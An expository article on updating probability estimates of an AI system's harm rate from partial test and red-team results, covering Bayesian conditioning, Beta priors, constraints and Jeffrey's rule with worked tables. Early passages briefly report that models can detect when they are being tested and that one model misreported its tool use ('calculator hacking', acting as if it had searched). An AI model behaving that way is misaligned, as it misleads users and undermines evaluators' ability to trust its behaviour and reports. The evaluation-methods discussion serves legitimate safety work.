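# Updating beliefs about an AI system's behaviour from partial test results, and what happens when the updater chooses the tests

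## The problem: a belief about behaviour and a few test results

Belief updating is a topic in probability theory and epistemology that concerns how people should change the probabilities they assign to outcomes when they get new information. The best-known rule, Bayesian conditioning, applies when the information is that some event has occurred. Physicists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed other rules for other kinds of information, such as an average or a rate. Belief updating is often needed in AI safety, where an evaluator who must judge how an AI system will behave in use typically has an opinion based on earlier systems, plus a few numbers from benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour).

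Those numbers are an imperfect guide to what happens after release. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a risk evaluation is meant to infer how a model will behave on queries that nobody has tried. The paper also shows that this inference can be shaky, because rewording a harmful query while keeping its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add that test suites may miss many real uses, that developers often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and that models can tell when they are being tested. An automated detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

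Their own method is to take the openings of past conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. Across 60 pairings of a type of misbehaviour with a model release, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the worst miss for GPT-5.4 was large. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was about 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 against 1.7).

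Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with a naive forecast, which used no tests of the new model and assumed that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was not more accurate on average. But among the categories whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in 8 of 11. An evaluator therefore has good reason to combine the old opinion with a new test result rather than rely on either alone, but it is difficult to know how to combine them.

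### A prior over four cases

Suppose the evaluator wants to forecast the next interaction with a system. The user's message is either an attack, meaning an attempt to extract harmful output, or an ordinary request. The response is either harmful or safe. This gives four possible cases, exactly one of which will occur. This finite list of cases is the *behaviour space*. An *event* is any set of cases from the list. For example, the event "the response is harmful" contains two of the four. The *prior* is the evaluator's probability distribution over the cases before taking the test results in question into account.

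This evaluator thinks that 20% of messages are attacks, and that the system responds harmfully to 10% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests. The last two figures are *conditional probabilities*. P(harm given attack) is the share of attacks that get a harmful response, which equals the probability that a message is an attack and gets a harmful response, divided by the probability that it is an attack. Multiplying the probability of each type of message by the conditional probability of each type of response gives the probability of each combination.

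| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| Ordinary request | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| Total | 0.028 | 0.972 | 1.000 |

The overall probability of harm is 0.028. Ordinary requests rarely lead to harm, but they are so common that they account for more than a quarter of that probability.

An *expected value* is an average over the cases, weighted by their probabilities. If the evaluator scores a harmful response to an attack as 5, a harmful response to an ordinary request as 1 and a safe response as 0, the expected severity of the next interaction is 5 × 0.020 + 1 × 0.008 = 0.108. A probability is also an expected value, since scoring every harmful case as 1 and every safe case as 0 gives 0.028 again. A rule that works for expected values will therefore also work for probabilities, which will be useful later.

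Developers often publish figures for one row of such a table at a time. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic separately discusses how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses benign ones. Calculating an overall rate from figures like these also requires the mix of traffic. If attacks made up only 1% of messages and the conditional probabilities above stayed the same, the overall harm rate would be 1.09% instead of 2.8%.

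### Conditioning and the averaging property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning as setting to zero the probability of every case that the evidence rules out, then multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If the evaluator learns that the next message is an attack, the bottom row of the table goes to zero and the top row, divided by 0.200, becomes 0.10 harmful and 0.90 safe. A safe response to an attack is still nine times as probable as a harmful one. Keeping such ratios is justified because the evidence is true in both of the remaining cases, and so gives no reason to favour either.

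Conditioning has a consequence that matters a great deal once someone starts choosing tests. Take any event A that the evaluator cares about and any event E whose truth a test will reveal. Weight the two possible posteriors (the probabilities after the update) by the chance of arriving at each:

P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)
= P(A and E) + P(A and not E) = P(A).

This *averaging property* means that, before a test, the evaluator's expected posterior equals the prior. The same two lines work for a test with any number of possible results, provided that exactly one must occur.

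Suppose a reliable checker reads the next response and returns "fail" if it is harmful and "pass" if it is safe, without showing the evaluator the message that prompted it. The probability that the message was an attack is 0.020 / 0.028, or about 0.714, after a fail and 0.180 / 0.972, or about 0.185, after a pass. The average of these, weighted by the chances of a fail and a pass, is 0.028 × 0.714 + 0.972 × 0.185 = 0.200, the same as before the check. Under conditioning, if one possible result would lower a probability, another must raise it. Here the evaluator can be 97% sure in advance that the result will be a pass, which would lower the probability of an attack slightly, but the rare fail would raise it enough to make up the difference.

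*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) treats the averaging property as common sense, because merely thinking about possible results adds no information and so should not change the prior. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a related claim in philosophy, is more contentious. It requires a person's present belief to equal the belief they expect to hold later, and Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that it faces numerous apparent counterexamples. For example, people who expect to forget something or to be drunk have no reason to defer now to what they will think then. These cases do not refute the averaging property, which is a theorem about people who will condition on whichever result occurs, but they do show that it can fail for anyone who updates in another way.

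### Uncertainty about the next interaction and about the rate

Two evaluators can agree on every probability in the table above and still have very different opinions. The first has seen millions of logged interactions and is certain that the table gives the long-run rates. The second is unsure how well the system resists attacks, and gives probability 0.75 to a 4% failure rate and 0.25 to a 28% failure rate, which average to the same 10%. Both would accept the same bets on the next interaction.

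The two evaluators make different predictions once they see a result. Suppose each of them sends the system one attack and gets a harmful response. The first evaluator regards this as a one-in-ten event and still expects the next attack to succeed with probability 0.10. The second raises the probability of the 28% rate from 0.25 to 0.70, and the probability that the next attack succeeds from 0.10 to 0.208. If the response had been safe, the second evaluator would have lowered the probability that the next attack succeeds to 0.088. The averaging property holds here too, since 0.1 × 0.208 + 0.9 × 0.088 = 0.100.

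The second evaluator also has a *higher-order probability*, which is a probability distribution over possible first-order distributions. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, compare it to drawing from an urn that holds several kinds of object in unknown proportions, or to tossing a coin of unknown bias. The person drawing from the urn has one set of probabilities for the next draw and another for what the urn contains, and averaging over the possible contents must reproduce the first set. Gaifman and Vasudevan also allow other readings, in which the first-order distributions are the opinions of an expert or the person's own later, better-informed opinions. The urn is the natural reading for an AI system, because the system will misbehave in deployment at some rate that the evaluator does not know.

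The difference determines whether conditioning on a tally can change the probability of the next result. In another of Gaifman and Vasudevan's examples, a person assigns probability 1/3 to one side of a coin, treats the tosses as independent, and then learns the outcome of 100 of them. Conditioning does not change the probability for the next toss, however lopsided the tally. Likewise, if an evaluator is certain of the table, a hundred attacks could all succeed and conditioning would still give 0.10 for the next one.

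### Why a reported rate is not an event

Now suppose the evaluator receives a different kind of information, a trusted report that the harm rate is 5%, and wants the four probabilities to reflect it.

Conditioning offers no direct way to do this. An event in the behaviour space is a set of ways in which the next interaction can go, and "the harm rate is 5%" is not such a set. It is compatible with both a harmful response and a safe one, so there is no case to set to zero. The four cases yield fifteen non-empty events, and checking them all shows that conditioning on any one of them never produces a harm probability of 0.05. The nearest value, 0.043, comes from conditioning on "either a safe response to an attack or a harmful response to an ordinary request", which nobody has observed. Edwin Jaynes, the physicist who did most to promote one of the alternatives, made the general point in a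 passage that Gaifman and Vasudevan quote. He excludes a claim about a distribution from Bayes' theorem because "it is not a statement about any event".

One response is to add a higher-order probability over harm rates, which enlarges the space so that the statement becomes an event. The evaluator with only two candidate rates cannot use this, because the corresponding overall rates are 1.6% and 6.4%, so 5% has probability zero. With a continuous spread of candidate rates, any exact rate still has probability zero, but the evaluator can usually condition on a narrow band around 5% and let the band shrink. *Superconditioning* (2024) addresses the wider problem of learning without a proposition to condition on, and represents the change of belief as conditioning in a more fine-grained space.

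The drawback is that the evaluator must have opinions about many more things. A rate of 5% could arise because attacks make up 44% of messages instead of 20%, with the rest of the table unchanged. It could also arise because attacks succeed 21% of the time, or because 3.75% of ordinary requests end badly. Conditioning in the enlarged space will weigh these explanations against one another, but this requires a joint prior over all three quantities. Gaifman and Vasudevan call the existence of such a prior "quite a substantial" assumption, which some people may reasonably reject. That seems right for a new AI system, because an evaluator may be able to defend a figure for each cell of the table without being able to defend any view of how errors in those figures are related.

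The other response is to keep the behaviour space as it is and treat the 5% as a requirement that the new distribution must meet. But as Shore and Johnson (1978) point out in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, infinitely many distributions usually meet a requirement of this sort. The three explanations above are three of them, so this response also needs some way to choose one.

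An earlier problem is that a red team observes a count, such as 5 harmful responses in 100, and not the rate itself. Uffink (1996) stresses that turning data into a requirement on a distribution takes a separate rule. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average, and Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory.

### Where the alternatives came from

The methods for picking one distribution came from several fields. In 1957, Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the distributions that match some known averages, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This rule ignores any existing opinion. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler had already introduced a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, now called *relative entropy*, and Kullback's 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics* made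 minimising it a general statistical method. Given a prior, one chooses the distribution that meets the requirements and departs least from the prior. Csiszar (1975) worked out the geometry of this method in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, where relative entropy acts like a squared distance, and named the closest distribution the *I-projection*.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey describes someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes 0.7 confident that it is green, with no event to condition on. *Jeffrey's rule* assigns new probabilities to a set of exclusive cases, here the colours, and keeps the relative probabilities within each case the same. Jeffrey was relaxed about this departure from orthodoxy, and wrote "I'm no Bayesian" in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, if the word means someone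 who updates only by conditioning.

The evaluator with the 5% report faces two questions. The first is which of these updates, if any, is right for that kind of information, and whether it agrees with what conditioning would give if the evaluator did have a higher-order probability. The second arises because someone chose to send attacks rather than ordinary requests, how many to send, and which tallies to pass on, and that person is often the evaluator whose belief is about to change. Can an updater with that much control bias the resulting belief, and can the choice of test do so before any result is in?

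## Writing the prior and the test results in a form that can be combined

Before combining a prior with a new test result, an evaluator has to write both as statements about the same probabilities. In the running example, the prior rests on three numbers, each of which needs a source: the share of requests that are attacks (20%), the harm rate under attack (10%) and the harm rate on ordinary requests (1%).

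### Where a prior comes from

The most convenient source is the previous model. Its logs can supply both the mix of traffic and the harm rates, and Williams and colleagues found last-known rates hard to beat where behaviour had changed little. But for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt during the deployment may account for some of that.

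Public results on many older models are another source for the prior. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) fits a statistical model to earlier systems' question-by-question scores, many of which are missing, and uses it to evaluate a new system with fewer queries. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) also predict a new model's answers from the records of old ones. They show that the range of plausible scores narrows more slowly when those predictions are wrong, so the old records save the most testing when the new model resembles its predecessors.

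When a behaviour has no record, the evaluator has to ask people. In the Delphi method, described in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), experts give estimates over several rounds and see anonymised feedback between rounds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls such exercises costly and slow, and notes a shortage of people who know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur. The workshop participants were strongly interested in whether language models could stand in for the experts, though some were concerned that the approach is new and lacks validation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries this and checks, among other things, whether the simulated experts' estimates vary with the difficulty of the task. The check is reasonable, but a panel could rank every task correctly and still estimate the harm rate at 10% when it is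 2%.

### Giving the prior a weight

An evaluator who expects a harm rate of 10% also has to decide how many test results it should take to change that estimate. One of the evaluators described earlier split their belief between just two failure rates under attack, 4% and 28%. If a red team then reported 40 harmful responses to 100 attacks, that evaluator would become practically certain that the rate was 28%, and their estimate could never rise above it.

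The usual remedy is a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over every rate between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, its density at rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1). If each attack succeeds independently with probability r, the probability of a particular sequence with s harmful and f safe responses is r^s × (1−r)^f. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + f, so a and b act like counts of harmful and safe responses from an imaginary earlier test. The mean is a / (a + b), and the sum a + b, called the *concentration*, measures the prior's weight as a number of observations.

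Suppose the evaluator holds a Beta(2, 18) prior on the harm rate under attack. Its mean is 2/20 = 0.10, as in the table, and it counts for as much as 20 attacks. After 40 harmful responses in 100, the posterior is Beta(42, 78), with a mean of 42/120 = 0.35. This is lower than the observed 0.40 because the prior still has one sixth of the weight:

(20/120) × 0.10 + (100/120) × 0.40 = 0.35.

The same observed proportion would have changed the estimate by a different amount if the sample size had been different. Two harmful responses in 5 would give an updated estimate of 0.16, and 400 in 1,000 would give 0.39.

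The evaluator should probably also be worried by this result. A Beta(2, 18) prior puts less than 0.1% probability on rates above 0.40, so either the earlier models were a poor guide or the red team's attacks are stronger than the ones the prior was about, and the formula gives 0.35 in both cases.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, measured how much the starting point matters. Their program forecasts whether an AI system will succeed on a benchmark item, using a Beta prior and up to 31 outcomes from the same system on the same benchmark. The prior mean is an average of public results, which summarise about 17.7 million responses, and the concentration is only two. They ran the program on 79 system-benchmark pairs, with eight random seeds each, and measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast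 and outcome (lower is better). The score fell from 0.253 with no outcomes to 0.174 with 31.

They then replayed the same outcomes with other priors. Prior means from 0.1 to 0.9 all scored between 0.174 and 0.175 after 31 outcomes, because by then the prior had only 2/33 of the weight. Raising the concentration to 32 gave a worse score of 0.192. Surprisingly, using the public average as the prior mean did slightly worse than using 0.5, scoring 0.2003 against 0.1996 when averaged over the different sample sizes. Before any outcomes arrived, the public average also did slightly worse than always guessing 0.5. Ergun and colleagues tuned their method on the same 79 pairs, so a concentration of two may not be the best choice elsewhere.

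The prior still matters for safety after many clean test results. Suppose two evaluators both use a concentration of two, but one has a prior mean of 0.5 and the other 0.01. After n safe responses and no harmful ones, their forecast probabilities of a harmful response are 1/(n + 2) and 0.02/(n + 2). The first is 50 times the second before testing begins, and this ratio stays the same after any number of clean results. At n = 31 the forecasts are 3.0% and 0.06%. That gap has little effect on a squared-error score, but in a service with a million conversations a day, the forecasts correspond to about 30,000 and 600 harmful responses a day.

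Default settings need the same care. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method for ending evaluations early. Its prior has a mean success rate of 50% and puts about 95% of its probability between 5% and 95%. According to the paper, 10 to 20 items should be enough to override a bad starting point. The prior seems sensible for a test of ability, but an evaluator who used it for the rate of harm on ordinary requests would start with only about a 2.5% probability that the rate is below 5%.

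### Turning a report into an equation

A Beta distribution describes one rate, so to change all four probabilities in the table, the evaluator needs to write the test result as a *linear constraint*, a requirement that fixes a probability, an expected value or a conditional probability of the new distribution. The new probabilities are p1 (attack, harmful response), p2 (attack, safe response), p3 (ordinary request, harmful response) and p4 (ordinary request, safe response). They must sum to 1, and the test result adds one more equation.

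| Report | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 5% of all responses are harmful | p1 + p3 = 0.05 |
| The mean severity score is 0.20 | 5 × p1 + 1 × p3 = 0.20 |
| 40% of attacks get a harmful response | 0.6 × p1 − 0.4 × p2 = 0 |

The first two rows follow directly from the definitions of an event and an expected value. The last row needs some algebra because a conditional probability is a ratio, which Gaifman and Vasudevan remove by multiplying through. If p1 / (p1 + p2) = 0.40, then p1 = 0.40 × (p1 + p2), so 0.6 × p1 − 0.4 × p2 = 0. This equation sets a mean score to 0, where a harmful response to an attack scores 0.6, a safe response to an attack scores −0.4, and an ordinary request scores 0. The method requires 0.40 to be a fixed number, since an unknown rate multiplied by an unknown probability would not be linear.

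A red-team result almost always belongs in the last row. Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attacks that produced harmful output. This rate is conditional on an attack because they sent only attacks. An evaluator who wrote a 40% rate as p1 + p3 = 0.40 would raise the overall probability of harm from 2.8% to 40%. The correct constraint, with everything else in the table unchanged, raises it to 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 8.8%.

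The red team's figure contains no information about how common attacks are, and the constraint does not fix their probability either. Any value of p1 + p2 satisfies the equation as long as p1 and p2 are in the ratio 2 to 3. The equation holds even when both are zero, in which case there are no attacks and the conditional probability is undefined. Keeping P(attack) at 0.20 is therefore an extra assumption, and an update rule may change that value.

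### What a single rate leaves out

Writing 0.40 into the equation applies the usual rule for turning data into a constraint. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (Uffink, 1996) shows that other rules can lead to very different distributions. The weakness of the usual rule is that it ignores sample size. Two harmful responses in 5 produce the same constraint as 400 in 1,000, so the evaluator treats every sample as if it were infinitely large and discards whatever the prior contained about that rate.

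Safety test suites are too small to justify this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that eight widely used suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, would have between a 14.9% and a 59.3% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models being compared.

Those calculations assume independent prompts, but designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one tends to fail on the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average size of a family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a suite is as precise as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. If the red team's 100 attacks came in families of ten with the same correlation,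 they would count as about 53 independent attacks, and the posterior mean under the Beta(2, 18) prior would be about 0.32 instead of 0.35. Kaur calls this use of the reduced count a rough approximation. In the extreme case of a skilled attacker who adapts each attempt to the last reply, Kaur treats a hundred attempts as one trial, and the evaluator has to repeat the whole campaign to get a second.

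The unit the evaluator counts also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a harmful result on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, nobody can work out from this count what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so that share belongs in the table. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, handle repeated responses by giving each prompt its own Beta distribution. They can then estimate the average rate or the rate on the worst prompt, which might matter more to an evaluator worried about a determined attacker.

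Definitions of success vary even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one method of attack and 31% for another. The study counted the first method as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but judged the second on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without any attack technique, to an older Llama model and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes output very random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In the running example, the behaviour space concerns the next interaction, so only a single-response rate can go into the constraint.

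Test results also depend on the scorer, usually another language model with a written standard, which labels each response as harmful or safe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tried every combination of prompts and scorers from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models. Changing the scorer moved the measured rate of unsafe responses more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. Some individual differences were large. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer labelled 97.4% of responses unsafe, while a scorer that was stricter about what counts as unsafe labelled about 12% of the same responses that way. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, but their rankings for privacy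 had a correlation of only 0.29.

Those scorers disagree partly because they apply different standards, but a scorer can also make mistakes by its own standard. If it catches a share T of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share F of the safe ones, a true harm rate r will on average be measured as T × r + F × (1 − r). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a scorer that is 80% accurate on both. The scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The problem is worse when harm is rare. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.01, a true rate of 0.1% on ordinary requests would be measured as about 1.1%, and nearly all of the reported harm would be false alarms. An evaluator who knows T and F can solve for r, but estimating T and F requires people to check a sample of the labels for each system separately.

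Finally, the test inputs differ from the inputs a system receives in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another, but only 0.057 to the real queries. This gap doesn't by itself discredit the benchmarks, because they are supposed to contain attacks and the real queries were mostly ordinary requests. For the top row of the table, the benchmarks should be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

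Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the gap matters. For types of prohibited content whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, OpenAI's set of difficult prompts would have predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for their simulation based on ordinary traffic. The difficult prompts had been selected from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The selection of tests is a large enough problem to need separate discussion.

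### When the test finds no failures

An exact constraint causes the most trouble when the observed rate is zero. Suppose the red team sends 100 attacks and every response is safe. Setting P(harm given attack) = 0 gives the case "attack, harmful response" a probability of zero, and no later update can raise it. Conditioning only rescales probabilities, as does Jeffrey's rule within each cell, so zero stays zero. The minimal-information update cannot raise it either, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a case the prior excluded. If an attack then produced a harmful response, the evaluator would have to condition on an event of probability zero, for which the ordinary formula is undefined.

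Several substitutes for zero are in use, and they differ a good deal.

| | 0 harmful in 100 | 0 harmful in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 0 |
| Add half a failure and half a success | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Mean after a Beta(2, 18) prior | 1.67% | 0.37% |
| 95% upper bound | 2.95% | 0.57% |

Ergun et al. and Williams et al. both add half a count to keep their estimates away from zero. The upper bound is instead the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be less likely. For n independent prompts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

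Kaur uses the column for 520 because that is the size of AdvBench, a popular set of attack prompts. A clean result on it limits the harm rate to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is useful evidence against a rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59.4% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. If an evaluator thought rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely beforehand, 520 safe responses would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate only from 50% to 44%.

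More testing can lower the bound, but for very rare harms the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The bound also covers only prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no limit on the rate of harm in deployment, because the failures could all come from kinds of prompts that the test almost never includes.

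### Using an interval instead of an exact value

The usual fix is to require only that the new probability fall within a range. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, mapped where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. They point out that a sample average almost never equals the true expected value, so exact constraints generally exclude the true distribution. With enough detailed constraints, the estimate also gives zero probability to any conditions in which nobody has seen the bird. They replace each exact constraint with a *box constraint*, which lets the expected value differ from the sample average by up to a chosen amount, and then pick the permitted distribution with the smallest relative entropy to a default. They prove that, with high probability, the result is nearly as good as the best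 distribution of its type, and that the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

If 100 attacks produce 40 harmful responses, a standard 95% interval for P(harm given attack) runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. This constraint can be written as two linear inequalities, 0.7 × p1 − 0.3 × p2 ≥ 0 and p1 ≤ p2, where p1 is the probability of an attack with a harmful response and p2 is the probability of an attack with a harmless one. If 520 attacks produce no harmful responses, the constraint is P(harm given attack) ≤ 0.0057, which still allows for a harmful response.

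An update that changes the prior as little as possible will stop at the nearest edge of the interval. The prior was 0.10, so the new value is 0.30, compared with 0.35 from the Beta–binomial model and 0.40 from the exact constraint. A 99% interval would have given about 0.27, so the result depends on the confidence level the evaluator chooses. If the red team had found 12 harmful responses in 100, the interval would have run from 0.06 to 0.20. The prior already lies in that range, so it would not have changed, whereas the Beta–binomial model would have moved it to 0.117. Intervals are therefore a crude way of weighing a prior against a sample, though they do not require the evaluator to specify how much weight the prior should get.

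A less crude option is to treat the value in the constraint as uncertain. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, require the constraint to hold only within a tolerance. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) gives the value a probability distribution that narrows as the sample grows, and carries that uncertainty through to the final probabilities. In the example, the evaluator could use the whole Beta(42, 78) distribution, with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.043. With the rest of the table unchanged, the overall probability of harm would be 7.8%, and uncertainty about the attack row would contribute a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

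All of these interval widths come from the sample size, and a larger sample will not correct a bad scorer or unrealistic attacks. If two reasonable scorers give rates of 12% and 45% on the same responses, an interval from either one alone is far too narrow. The evaluator can run several scorers and take a range that covers them all. But the evaluator often has no data on how much the difference between the red team's attacks and real ones should widen the interval, and has to use judgement, as with much of the prior.

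## Jeffrey's rule: new probabilities for a set of exclusive cases

Suppose the evaluator monitors live traffic for long enough to be sure that 5% of all responses are harmful, rather than the 2.8% in the original table. That figure doesn't determine how the 5% or the other 95% divides between attacks and ordinary requests. Jeffrey's rule keeps the prior's proportions within each group.

### The formula and its one assumption

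A *partition* is a list of events, called cells, of which exactly one must occur. "Harmful" and "safe" form a partition of the behaviour space, and so do "attack" and "ordinary request". Let the cells be E1 to En, let P be the prior, and let e1 to en be the new probabilities of the cells, which add up to 1. The rule assumes *rigidity*, meaning that the new distribution Q agrees with P about everything inside each cell:

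Q(A given Ei) = P(A given Ei), for every event A and every cell Ei.

The formula follows in two lines. Any distribution satisfies

Q(A) = Q(E1) × Q(A given E1) + … + Q(En) × Q(A given En),

and substituting the new cell probabilities and the rigidity condition gives

Q(A) = e1 × P(A given E1) + … + en × P(A given En).

Conditioning is the special case in which one cell, E1, gets probability 1 and the others get 0, so the new probability of A is P(A given E1).

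In the example, P(attack given harm) is 0.714 and P(attack given safe) is 0.185, as before. The new probability of an attack is therefore 0.05 × 0.714 + 0.95 × 0.185 = 0.212, up from 0.200. The whole table becomes:

| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.036 | 0.176 | 0.212 |
| Ordinary request | 0.014 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Total | 0.050 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

The rule multiplies the probabilities of both harmful cases by 1.79 and of both safe cases by 0.98. The probability of an attack barely changes, because harm is still rare, but the harm rate rises from 10% to 16.9% under attack and from 1% to 1.8% on ordinary requests. The evaluator did not learn these two new rates from the monitoring, but derived them by assuming rigidity.

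A red team's attack success rate of 40% can't go into the formula directly, because it doesn't give a new probability for any cell. If we also assume that attacks stay at 20% of traffic, we get three cells with probabilities 0.08 (attack, harmful), 0.12 (attack, safe) and 0.80 (ordinary request).

### When rigidity fails

Rigidity is a judgement about what the evidence bears on, and it is easy to get wrong. If harm rose to 5% only because there were more attacks, attacks would account for 89% of it. Their share would be 84% if the rise came only from more successful attacks, and 40% if it came only from ordinary requests. Rigidity keeps the share at 71%, which matches none of these cases. This compromise might be reasonable for someone with no idea why harm rose, but it would be wrong for anyone who knew the reason.

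Suppose the monitoring team adds that all the extra harm came from one method of attack, such as asking the model to play a character, and that harmful responses to ordinary requests are still 0.8% of traffic. The table above gives 1.4% for these. The evaluator has now learned how the harm arises as well as how common it is, and *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) recommends a non-rigid update for this kind of case. Its generalisation of Jeffrey's rule lets evidence change both the probability of an event and the probabilities of the different ways it could come about.

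A finer partition is enough here. With cells for "attack, harmful" (0.042), "ordinary request, harmful" (0.008) and "safe" (0.950), Jeffrey's rule gives an attack probability of 0.218. The harm rate under attack rises to 19.3%, and the rate on ordinary requests stays close to 1%.

Jonathan Weisberg (2009) found a less obvious failure, which occurs when evidence later turns out to be unreliable. Suppose the 5% came from an automated scorer, and the evaluator had always thought there was a 10% chance that the scorer was broken, whether or not the next response was harmful. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the cells "harmful" and "safe" keeps that probability at 10% within each cell, so harm and the state of the scorer remain independent. If the evaluator then learns that the scorer is broken and conditions on this, the probability of harm stays at 5%, when it should return to 2.8%.

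Weisberg concluded that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can handle such discoveries. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails. In the example, the evaluator should have used four cells, combining harmful or safe with a working or broken scorer. If the probability of harm given a broken scorer stays at 2.8%, and the probability given a working one rises to 5.24%, the overall probability of harm is still 5%, and later discovering that the scorer is broken returns it to 2.8%. Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a different rule for evidence whose meaning depends on which background theory is true.

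Wagner's remedy works for the broken scorer, but only if the evaluator thinks of the possible fault before updating. Evaluations can go wrong in many ways that nobody lists in advance, and the evaluator would have to redo the update from the old prior after finding one of those faults.

### The update as conditioning in a larger space

Jeffrey offered his rule for cases where there is no event to condition on, but it is always possible to invent one. Imagine a bell that rings whenever the next response will be harmful, and rings 54.7% of the time when it will be safe. Hearing the bell and conditioning on it gives a harm probability of

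0.028 / (0.028 + 0.972 × 0.547) = 0.05.

If the bell's chance of ringing depends only on whether the response is harmful, not on the type of message, the other probabilities are also the same as in the table above.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell (1982) showed that a new distribution Q can come from conditioning the prior P in some larger space if and only if the ratio of new to old probability has an upper limit across all cases. The bell's chance of ringing in each case is then that case's ratio divided by the largest ratio. On a finite behaviour space, the condition fails only if Q gives positive probability to a case that P gives zero. Jeffrey's rule never does this, so every application of it on a finite space can be represented as conditioning in a larger space.

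The bell exists for almost any change of opinion, including a foolish one, so its existence is no evidence that the change was right. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2002) ask whether the rule agrees with conditioning in a space that describes how the report actually came about. The answer depends on how someone chose what to report.

### Two reports in different orders

Suppose that after the monitoring result the evaluator learns that attacks are 30% of traffic. The evaluator now applies Jeffrey's rule to the cases "attack" and "ordinary request". The rule leaves the revised harm rate within each case unchanged, so the probability of harm becomes 0.30 × 0.169 + 0.70 × 0.018 = 0.063. This replaces the 5% figure, even though the evaluator has no new reason to doubt it.

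In the reverse order, learning that attacks are 30% of traffic raises the probability of harm to 0.037, and learning the 5% harm rate then moves the probability of an attack to 0.307. In both orders, the final probabilities match the later report exactly but not the earlier one.

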